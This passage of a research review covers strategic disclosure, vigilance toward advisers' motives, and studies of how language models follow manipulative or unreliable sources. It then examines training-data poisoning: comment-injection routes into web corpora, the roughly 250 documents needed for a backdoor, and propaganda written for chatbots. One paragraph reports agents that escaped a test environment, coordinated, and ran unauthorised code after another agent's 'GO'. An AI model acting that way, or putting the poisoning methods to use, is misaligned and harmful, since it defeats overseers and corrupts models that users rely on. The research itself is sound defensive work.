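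Real prosecutors can hide results they don't like, and Kamenica (2019), in a review of this literature, agrees that the model gives the source unusual power to commit itself. But the outcomes are the same if the source publicly chooses how much to learn and then decides which results to reveal, as long as it can prove what it reveals. This is because of unravelling, in which a judge who saw the prosecutor order a test assumes the worst about a missing result. The reader therefore needs to know which tests the source ran, but knowing this doesn't protect the reader from a test chosen to suit the source. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply the model to lobbyists who fund studies and to sellers who offer free trials.

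### When a selected sample tells more than a random one

A source often has more evidence than it has room to show. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether a reader is better off with a few observations drawn at random or with the best few from a larger set. For example, an exam candidate might choose which questions to answer, or a researcher might give a new drug to the healthiest patients. The number of observations is the same in both cases, and the reader knows how large the original set was and allows for it.

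How much a reader can learn from a source that reports only the highest of ten observations depends on the noise. Suppose each observation is the true quality plus a random error. The highest of ten tends to overstate the true quality, but the reader can subtract the expected overstatement. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the highest of ten varies from one set to the next.

Suppose a single observation has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), very high values are so rare that the highest of ten observations is quite predictable, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. A reader therefore learns more from one cherry-picked observation than from one random observation. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a much longer upper tail, the highest of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.24, so selection makes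 the evidence worse. The Gumbel distribution falls between these two. Selection shifts the observation upwards without changing the shape of the noise, so the reader learns the same amount from either kind of observation.

Standard deviations are only a rough guide, and Di Tillio and colleagues compare error rates more carefully. An evaluator accepts a product if the observation is above some cutoff. With a selected observation, the evaluator can raise the cutoff until bad products are accepted exactly as often as they would be with a random one. The evaluator then wrongly rejects fewer good products than with a random observation if the noise is normal, but more if it is exponential. With normal noise, the evaluator can learn the truth from the best observation alone as the original set grows without limit.

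In the calculation with three heads out of ten, selection destroyed nearly all the evidence because a coin toss has only two outcomes, so the best of ten tosses is almost always heads whatever the coin. Exam answers vary more in quality, so the best of ten still shows how good the candidate is.

The type of selection also matters. With normal noise, showing the best few observations helps the reader, but discarding everything below a fixed cutoff hurts them. In the 2018 working version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues also consider readers who don't know how much the source had to choose from, and find that this uncertainty tends to harm them. They also report that selection can benefit even a reader who doesn't suspect it at all, if that reader was initially strongly inclined to reject the product. Such a reader accepts more products, both good and bad, and the benefit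 of the extra good ones can outweigh the harm of the extra bad ones.

### How long a source can keep a reader in the dark

Bird and Frug work out when the effects of cherry-picking disappear over time for a reader who gets a new report every month. In their main example, a source receives two independent pieces of evidence in each period, each either good or bad. The source can't invent evidence and must publish exactly one of the two pieces.

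Suppose the source is a firm. If the firm is sound, each piece of evidence is good with probability 4/5, and if it is unsound, with probability 1/5. A sound firm has to publish good news whenever both pieces are good, which happens 64% of the time. An unsound firm can publish good news only when at least one piece is good, which happens 36% of the time. The long-run share of good reports will therefore be at least 64% for a sound firm and at most 36% for an unsound one, whatever either firm does, so a patient reader will find out which kind it is.

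Now suppose the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5. A sound firm has to publish good news at least 36% of the time, while an unsound firm can publish it up to 64% of the time. Both can therefore publish good news exactly half the time, and then the reader learns nothing from any number of true, verifiable reports. In symmetric cases like these, the firms can do this unless each piece of evidence is right more than about 71% of the time.

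Bird and Frug generalise this into a *manipulation-proof law of large numbers*. In each possible state of the world, the source can produce a certain set of long-run mixes of reports. If no two states share a mix, the reader's beliefs converge to the truth however the source behaves, although the source may still be able to slow the convergence. If several states have the same set of mixes, the source can bring about any long-run distribution of beliefs about those states that averages to the reader's prior. It then has as much power over the reader's eventual beliefs as the prosecutor had, without any control over the test.

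Learning can also fail for some states and succeed for others. Suppose good evidence turns up 20% of the time for a weak firm, 50% for a middling one and 80% for a strong one. The possible share of good reports is then 4–36% for the weak firm, 25–75% for the middling one and 64–96% for the strong one. The source can make a middling firm look weak or strong, but it can't make a weak firm look strong.

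A reader who sets the reporting rules can use this to decide how much discretion to allow. Suppose each piece of evidence is right 4/5 of the time and a firm picks one piece out of three to publish. A sound firm must then publish good news at least 51% of the time, and an unsound firm can do so at most 49% of the time, so a reader who sees enough reports can tell which kind of firm it is. If the firm picks one piece out of four, the limits become 41% and 59%, and an unsound firm can publish good news as often as a sound one.

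Publishing good news whenever possible is a poor strategy for the source. With probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, sound firms issue good reports 84% of the time and unsound ones 64%, so a reader who understands the strategy can tell them apart. Bird and Frug show that a firm does better by publishing good news only until a rating agency approves the firm, then switching to reports that reveal nothing and so give the agency no reason to withdraw its approval. With some refinements, this brings the firm's success rate arbitrarily close to the prosecutor's, unless the agency starts out less than one good report short of being convinced.

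A source has to know something about the answer to keep a reader from learning it. Bird and Frug imagine a bureaucrat who wants to prevent any reform but doesn't know at first which reform the evidence favours. If each piece of evidence is right 3/5 of the time, the bureaucrat can see two pieces in each of the first seven periods and publish one at random. After that, the bureaucrat knows enough to choose reports that teach the politician in charge nothing more. The seven pieces already published can make the politician at most 94.5% sure, so a politician who insists on 95% will never act.

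### Weighing advice by the adviser's motives

An adviser may offer only a recommendation, with no evidence that the listener can check. The listener then has to rely on *vigilance*, which means adjusting belief in a message for the competence and motives of its source. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, model the part that concerns motives. They assume that a speaker cares partly about the listener and partly about themselves:

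R_joint(a) = λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

Here a is an action the listener might take, R_L is what the listener gets from it and R_S is what the speaker gets. The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone purely altruistic. The speaker then chooses what to say, u, by imagining a naive listener who acts on it with probability π(a | u):

P_S(u) ∝ exp{β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u)}

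The sum runs over the possible actions, and a larger β means that the speaker picks the most rewarding statement more reliably. Finally, a vigilant listener works backwards from the statement to what the action is worth:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

For example, suppose a listener is choosing between credit cards A and B. One card is worth 1 to them and the other 0, and either is equally likely to be the better one. A stranger with λ = 0.2 recommends card A and will earn a bonus worth 1 if the listener takes it. Let β be 3, and let the naive listener always follow advice.

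If card A is the better one, recommending it is worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 to the stranger, and recommending B is worth nothing. The formula then has the stranger recommend A 95% of the time. If card B is better, recommending A is still worth 0.8, compared with 0.2 for B, so the stranger recommends A 86% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.11, and the listener's belief that A is better rises from 50% to 53%. The same calculation for a friend with λ = 0.8, and for advisers without a bonus, gives:

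| Adviser recommending card A | Belief that A is better, no bonus | Belief that A is better, with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger (λ = 0.2) | 65% | 53% |
| Friend (λ = 0.8) | 92% | 87% |

The bonus weakens the stranger's advice more than the friend's. The model also explains why people trust advice that goes against the adviser's interests. If the stranger gives up the bonus by recommending card B, the listener should be 75% sure that B is better, compared with 65% if there had been no bonus.

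Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 Americans. Participants read about recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine and rated how good the recommended option was. In the credit card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who stood to earn $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in each scenario.

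This supports the model less than it seems to, because a crude rule that subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence fitted the ratings slightly better overall. The model and the rule make different predictions when the speaker and the listener gain together. In a second experiment, with 555 people, the adviser and the listener would split the referral bonus, and the other scenarios linked their gains in similar ways. Larger incentives now made people trust the advice more, as the model predicts. The correlations with the model were 0.96, while those with the subtraction rule were negative.

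People therefore don't simply distrust anyone who is being paid. Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that people might still be switching between simple rules to suit the situation. The experimenters also excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the incentives were shared, and they showed each participant all 16 combinations, which makes the incentives hard to overlook.

### When weak evidence backfires

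Suppose a prosecutor's only witness offers a bit of circumstantial evidence. A juror might reasonably become less confident of guilt, because a prosecutor with a better witness would have called them. This is the *weak evidence effect*, and it rests on the same reasoning as unravelling.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested it with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that a judge can't see. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

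Suppose the "long" contestant shows a 6-inch stick, and all lengths are equally likely. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four sticks should average 5 inches, so the overall average is about 5.2. If the contestant showed the longest stick, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches, and the overall average is about 4. Even a 7-inch stick, if it is the longest, implies an overall average of about 4.6, which is below the 5 inches expected before seeing any stick.

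Barnett and colleagues first asked 723 participants which sticks they thought each contestant would show, and then had them act as judge. About two-thirds expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence. For these participants, a weak stick backfired, and their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The remaining third stayed near neutral, at 50.1.

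The experiment didn't assign people their expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking. A rival theory holds that people treat any evidence below some minimum strength as counting against the claim it is meant to support, whoever presents it. This theory fitted the judgements slightly worse than the theory based on motives, but the difference was well within the statistical uncertainty. However, it doesn't explain why people's expectations about the contestants predicted their judgements as well as they did.

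### How language models weigh the sources in their prompts

People increasingly use language models to read adverts, forum posts and messages from other programs for them. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take into account the interests behind such material.

The first experiment was a guessing game in which one player sees another's answer. Sometimes the other player offered the number as advice, and sometimes the first player saw it secretly. Like people, both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted their guesses less when the number was offered as advice than when they saw it secretly. When asked to reason step by step, the models adjusted their guesses more. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, compared with 34–37%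 for people.

Wu and colleagues then gave ten models the scenarios about credit cards, houses and medicines. They asked each model how benevolent the advisers were and how attractive the incentives were. They put those answers into the formulas of Oktar and colleagues and measured how closely the model's opinion of the product matched the result. The correlation was 0.79 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and higher for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. Three smaller models had lower correlations: 0.61 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.35 for Llama 3.2-3B and 0.29 for Gemma 3-4B.

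Models trained to reason at length before answering also did worse than the best conventional ones. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the advice was addressed to the model but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received the advice.

For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. They tested three of the models, asking the question in four ways. Agreement with the rational model fell almost to zero. Agreement partly recovered when they added a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. The improvement was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations.

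| Model | Structured scenarios | Sponsored videos | Sponsored videos, with the prompt about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The models also did better on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest, which suggests that the other details distracted them. Still, the drop probably exaggerates how gullible they were. Every speaker in the videos was a YouTuber with a sponsor, so a model's opinions had less variation in motives to track than in the structured scenarios, where speakers ranged from a partner with nothing to gain to a stranger earning $1,000. A transcript also contains information about the product, which a sensible reader would use but the formulas leave out.

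In *The SMeL Test* (short for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) look at sources that are unreliable for any reason. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters that no model could already know about, and generated documents about them in the style of particular websites. For example, an encyclopedia article might give an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction mentions $9.5 billion. They gave each document a web address and instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

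When the encyclopedia and the fan fiction disagreed, models usually gave the encyclopedia's answer. Across all the pairings of reliable and unreliable sources, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong 1–7% of the time and GPT-4o 10–34% of the time. Models did much worse when only the dubious source had an answer and the right response was "I don't know". GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated the dubious source's figure at least 95% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B at least 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it still repeated 37% of the figures from the anonymous forum 4chan and 71% of those from fan fiction.

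In a third task, models wrote a factual summary from one reliable and one unreliable document. Claims from fan fiction got into about half of o3's summaries and about one in seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one case, Gemini's reasoning included the point that fan fiction is creative writing and needs corroboration, but its summary still listed a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

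When asked directly, all of the models could correctly say which sources were more trustworthy. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that the models often fail to act on judgements they can make. A model that repeats the only figure available is not doing what it was instructed to do, even though a poor source is some evidence about an agency nobody has heard of. A user who sees a plain number also has no way of knowing that it came from a story.

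The models in both studies are now old. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested six newer ones in *Under the Influence* (2026) and found a similar gap. Their study was partly motivated by an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and coordinated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems, but it ran unauthorised code after another agent posted the word "GO" and an artificial deadline.

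Robinson and colleagues gave agents 24 tasks of three kinds. The agents had to find a safe download among real websites that included malware, pick the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or choose which of four proposed code changes fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them suggestions, with instructions either to help or to mislead.

Without advice, the agents solved 67–74% of the tasks on average. Malicious advice lowered this by 40.6 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9 points. The average loss from malicious advice was largest for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 48 points, and smallest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 28. The other models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the coding tasks. Being good at a task didn't reliably protect a model from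 malicious advice about it.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the suggested actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). The average was −0.47 for malicious suggestions and 0.54 for helpful ones, so the agents could tell the difference when asked. They may have followed bad advice anyway partly because their instructions introduced the adviser, which an agent could take as a sign that its user trusted the adviser.

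Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies: a warning that the suggestions might be manipulative, and a "vigilance harness" that splits the decision into separate queries. One query extracts the suggested action, another rates it without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The harness uses the ratings to update its estimate of the adviser's usefulness. It follows a suggestion that conflicts with the agent's own choice only if that estimate exceeds the agent's estimated ability at the task.

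| | Change from baseline, malicious advice | Change from baseline, helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −40.6 points | +19.9 points |
| Warning | −22.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 points | +2.7 points |

With the harness, agents performed almost as if they had no adviser, because a suggestion needs a high rating to change an agent's choice. The adviser starts with a usefulness of 0.5, and a suggestion with a positive rating v raises this to 0.5 + 0.25v². An agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time will therefore overrule its own choice only for suggestions rated above 0.89. If every task counts equally, these averages imply that the harness is worth using when more than about a third of the advice is malicious. The threshold would be lower for an agent that might wipe a computer by following a bad link.

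## Tracing how data reach a training set

A forum post is usually recognizable as one in an agent's prompt, but often not in training data, because a crawler has already copied the page, another program has extracted the text, and filters have discarded most pages. These steps are part of the evidence channel. The developer runs many of them, so it can estimate how likely planted text is to reach the model and at which step it would be easiest to stop.

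### The route of a web comment

In *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus that comes mostly from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trace how a comment that a stranger leaves under an article could end up in such a corpus. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

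P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is *injectable* if an outsider can add text to it. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many corpora draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. A comment is *captured* if it remains after the page is converted to plain text. To measure this without posting anything on real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies of the pages with planted ones and ran a standard extraction tool, which kept 71.9%. Of the pages with captured comments, 5.5% passed the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open corpus.

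The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, a common example in earlier poisoning research, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus, after the filters have removed most pages. If the filters remove pages with comments at about the same rate as other pages, an attacker who reached every comment section would affect around 2.4% of the finished corpus (3.4% × 71.9%).

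An attacker is unlikely to get close to that. In a separate count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If only those pages count as injectable, the chance of inclusion drops to about 0.03%. Sites may also block automated posting in ways that aren't visible in a saved copy. Other developers also use different crawlers and filters.

Text in adverts has practically no chance of being captured by Common Crawl, although adverts seem like an easier route because anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running the scripts that fetch the adverts. Among more than a million advertising slots in the archive, the researchers found no text adverts, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but usually inside a frame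 whose contents the surrounding page can't read. About 6% of the units contained readable text, all of which was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code rather than text written by an advertiser.

### What halving a stage buys

Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the chance of inclusion. The table also gives the number of randomly chosen pages an attacker would have to try to get 250 planted documents into the corpus on average. In the backdoor experiments, 250 documents were enough.

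| Defence | Chance of inclusion | Pages to try for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 186,000 |
| Halve any one stage | 0.067% | 372,000 |
| Halve all three | 0.017% | 1.5 million |

Attackers don't have to choose pages at random, though. They can see which pages have a comment box and skip the 96.6% that don't, which makes their chance of inclusion 4%. Halving the number of pages with comments wouldn't lower that chance, and it would only affect attackers who ran out of pages. Site owners decide whether to allow comments, but they can help more by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and removing repetitive comments.

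The developer controls the filters and usually the extraction tool, while the crawler's operator decides whether scripts run. Extraction looks like the better place to intervene, because a stricter page filter would throw out good articles along with the comments under them. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping out comments before converting the page, or filtering them separately from the article. Stripping out all comments would bring the 71.9% close to zero, but would also remove genuine discussions.

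Halving also does little against a persistent attacker, who can post twice as much. An attacker who tries a million random pages can expect to plant about 1,345 documents in the corpus, and the developer would have to halve that number three times to bring it below 250.

### What the filters remove

The 5.5% is what remains after three filters. Simple rules about things like length, repetition and blocked addresses keep 28.8% of the pages. A check for English keeps 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier keeps 47.1% of the rest. Removing duplicates made no difference, probably because the tool compares whole documents, and the same comment under two articles appears in two different documents.

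The filters removed 94.5% of the planted pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the same pages when those kept their original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant effect of swapping in planted text. The filters mostly remove poor pages, regardless of who commented on them. They reduce the number of planted documents 18-fold and the number of clean ones 14-fold, so the planted share of the remaining text falls by only about a quarter. The filters are therefore a much better defence if the damage depends on the number of planted documents than if it depends on their share.

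One comment that passed the filters claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and its page scored about 300 times the minimum on the quality classifier. The researchers also had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but the rewritten comments were not significantly more likely to pass. An adaptive attacker may gain little from rewriting comments, but only because comments have so little effect on the filters' decisions.

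Synthetic rewriting is more selective. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time, and checked what was left:

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
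| The trigger for unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company is better than a rival | 65.3% |

The unsafe answers survived 70% of the time, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. Rewriting therefore helps against attacks that rely on odd strings but does much less against ordinary propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves the claims. It also protects developers only if they don't train on the original pages too.

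### How many planted documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. Each planted document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

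The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average surprise per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest models', so diluting them 20-fold made almost no difference.

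The pattern also held for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and for *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a trained model to a purpose. When the researchers planted fine-tuning examples to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

These behaviours are simple, and more complicated ones may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

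The figure of 250 documents is also hard to apply to comments, because the planted comments were much shorter, averaging 37.5 words (roughly 50 tokens) compared with 1,680 tokens for the planted documents. So 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much planted text as 250 documents would, and the page counts in the table on halving may be much too low.

### Before and after instruction tuning

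Graf and colleagues instead tested for a general preference with no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing planted exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a new answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted exchanges preferred the promoted company 52–55% of the time.

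Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the planted shares can be converted into numbers of tokens:

| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
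| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Before instruction tuning, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift well. Models trained on similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts, even though the planted share of their training data differed tenfold. This agrees with the backdoor result, at least until the shift levels off at around 20 points.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations so that it behaves like an assistant, removed much of the effect, especially from larger models. At the highest planted share, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%. Each score is based on 20 unseen comparisons per pair of companies, so the two or three points remaining in the largest model could easily be noise. When the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, the largest model showed no remaining shift.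 This is reassuring about brand preferences but is weak evidence about backdoors, because instruction tuning may never affect a behaviour that appears only after an unusual trigger.

### Why a theory of poisoning depends on the share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much a model's predictions of ordinary, clean text get worse as the corruption rate ε rises. In their experiments, the relative increase in perplexity Δ roughly follows a power law:

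Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a determines how much a cleaner corpus helps. Halving the corruption rate reduces the damage by 75% if a is 2, by 50% if a is 1, and by 29% if a is 1/2.

There is a simple argument that the exponent a should be 2. Training on clean data brings the model's parameters to a smooth minimum of the error. A little poison moves them a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the error grows with the square of the distance. But the exponents in real training runs aren't whole numbers, and they change with the model's size and the length of training.

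To explain this, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified model of learning in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful signal. The chance that an example's size exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extreme examples. The learner clips everything above a level τ. Raising τ keeps more of the signal but gives each planted example more influence, and the best τ balances the two. The result depends on how much data there is for each feature that the learner has to estimate:

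- **Scarce data.** A planted example lands on a feature with too few clean examples to outweigh it. A few features, in proportion to ε, therefore have errors of order τ², and the damage is about K × τ^(−q) + C × ε × τ². With the best τ, it scales as ε^(q/(q+2)).
- **Plentiful data.** Every feature has many clean examples and some planted ones, which dilutes the planted influence to about ε × τ. The damage is proportional to (A × τ^(−(q−1)) + B × ε × τ)², which at the best τ scales as ε^(2−2/q).

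If q is 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1. Cutting the corruption rate by a factor of 100 then reduces the damage 10-fold when data are scarce and 100-fold when they are plentiful. (For q below about 1.24, the order reverses, and the exponent is larger when data are scarce.)

This is consistent with the finding that 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, because the theory concerns average quality on clean text, while the backdoor experiments measured what happens after a trigger. If the corpus grows while the number of planted documents stays at 250, their share shrinks and the general damage should shrink too, but the backdoor can work as well as before.

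The theory hints at a partial explanation. A strange trigger resembles a feature with no clean examples, so clean text about other things can't dilute what the model learns about it. This doesn't explain every case, because the web is full of clean text about Boeing and Airbus, and the number of planted tokens still predicted the shift in preference. The backdoor researchers raise another possibility, that larger models learn more from each example and that this offsets the dilution.

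The theory is exact only for the simplified learner. Applying it to language models requires further assumptions. Halder and colleagues also used higher corruption rates than backdoor researchers do. Neither line of work gives a guarantee against the worst data an adversary could choose.

### Campaigns that write for language models

Some organisations already publish text with language models in mind. *Чат-ботам готовят «нужную» картину мира* (Antipov, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website with no named staff that published 124 reports on Israel and Gaza in nine days. Nearly every title was a question someone might ask a chatbot. US filings connect the site to a company working for the Israeli government's advertising agency. The site acknowledges the funding but denies that the sponsor chooses topics or approves conclusions.

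A contract for another firm, Clock Tower X, included creating websites and content that could influence GPT's answers. Common Crawl captured pages from the firm's ten sites 912 times in the first half of 2026. Those captures only place the pages in Common Crawl's archive, and Antipov reports no evidence that the Hanover reports have entered any model's training data.

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than people, and called this "LLM grooming".

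DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab couldn't test whether a model had learned from them, because the open model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data only up to December 2023. The lab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest.

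The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The archive held at least 17 copies of the article from 2023. But the lab couldn't get the model to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were archived without their text because scripts load it, which also keeps adverts out of the archive.

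DFRLab concludes that training data have "already been compromised". The RT result shows that propaganda can get into a model, but not that the model repeats the claims when someone asks about Ukraine. RT also wrote the article for human readers.

Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims differ. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots did so in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that report for using obscure prompts and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation. Its own audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, mostly in response to very specific questions that reputable outlets hadn't covered.

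The audit attributes this to *data voids*, topics on which good information is scarce, rather than to grooming. But both explanations could be true, since someone trying to influence a chatbot would do well to write about topics nobody else covers. The audit was also small, and the chatbots could search the web, so their answers can't show what they learned in training.

The same goes for a larger study by the think tank Demos, which InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes. About one in six of 3,000 chatbot answers supported or amplified claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, while 52% directly refuted them. Demos was particularly concerned about false material that chatbots find through live search. A developer can block a site from search at any time, but removing what a model has already learned is much harder.

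The best evidence that published propaganda changes models through training comes from state media, which governments produce mainly for people rather than for models. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one open corpus matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The figure reached 24% for some documents about political leaders and institutions. They then further pretrained Llama 2 13B on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. These documents were concentrated at the end of training, so they would probably matter less if they were scattered through a normal corpus.

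Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders 75.3% of the time. Other differences between Chinese and English text could contribute, but this result and the training experiment together make an effect of state media quite plausible.

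The mix of state media in a corpus can also change without anyone publishing more propaganda. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined FineWeb, a widely used corpus, after filtering. Among English pages from state-owned or state-funded media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters in this group began to block crawlers. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages barely changed, from about 0.14% to 0.18%. But state media supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages, and more than half of those state media pages came from controlled outlets.

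*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how one developer filtered Russian-language web text by topic. Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as LGBT rights, so a crawl of Russian pages overrepresents the state's position even if each page sincerely expresses its author's opinion.

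## How much corrupted data a learner can tolerate

A developer who can't find the planted examples in a dataset may still be able to limit how many there are. Learning theorists study how much harm an adversary can do at a given *corruption rate*, the share of examples it controls. They assume it plants the worst possible examples, so their guarantees hold even against an *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and designs data to pass it.

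### Choosing a corruption model

The harm also depends on what the adversary may do with its share of the data. These are the most common assumptions:

| Model | Who picks the corrupted examples | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance | Their labels flip |
| Malicious label noise | Chance | The adversary decides whether to flip each label |
| Huber contamination | Chance | They come from a distribution that the adversary fixed in advance |
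| Malicious noise | Chance | The adversary replaces them with anything, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones |
| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing all the data | The adversary replaces them with anything |

Random label noise does little harm if the learner has enough data. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, considers a learner that sorts inputs into two classes, such as wanted and unwanted email. If a rule misclassifies a share R of inputs and noise flips a share η of the labels, the rule disagrees with η + R(1 − 2η) of the labels. At 30% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with a 5% error disagrees with 32%. The best rule therefore still fits best at any noise rate below one half, but the learner needs more data to identify it. The amount grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², so the learner needs about 6 times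 as much data at 30% noise as without noise, and 100 times as much at 45%.

Malicious label noise is no harder than random label noise for a learner that picks the best-fitting rule, as long as the true rule is among its options. This is because every label the adversary leaves alone is one more that agrees with the true rule.

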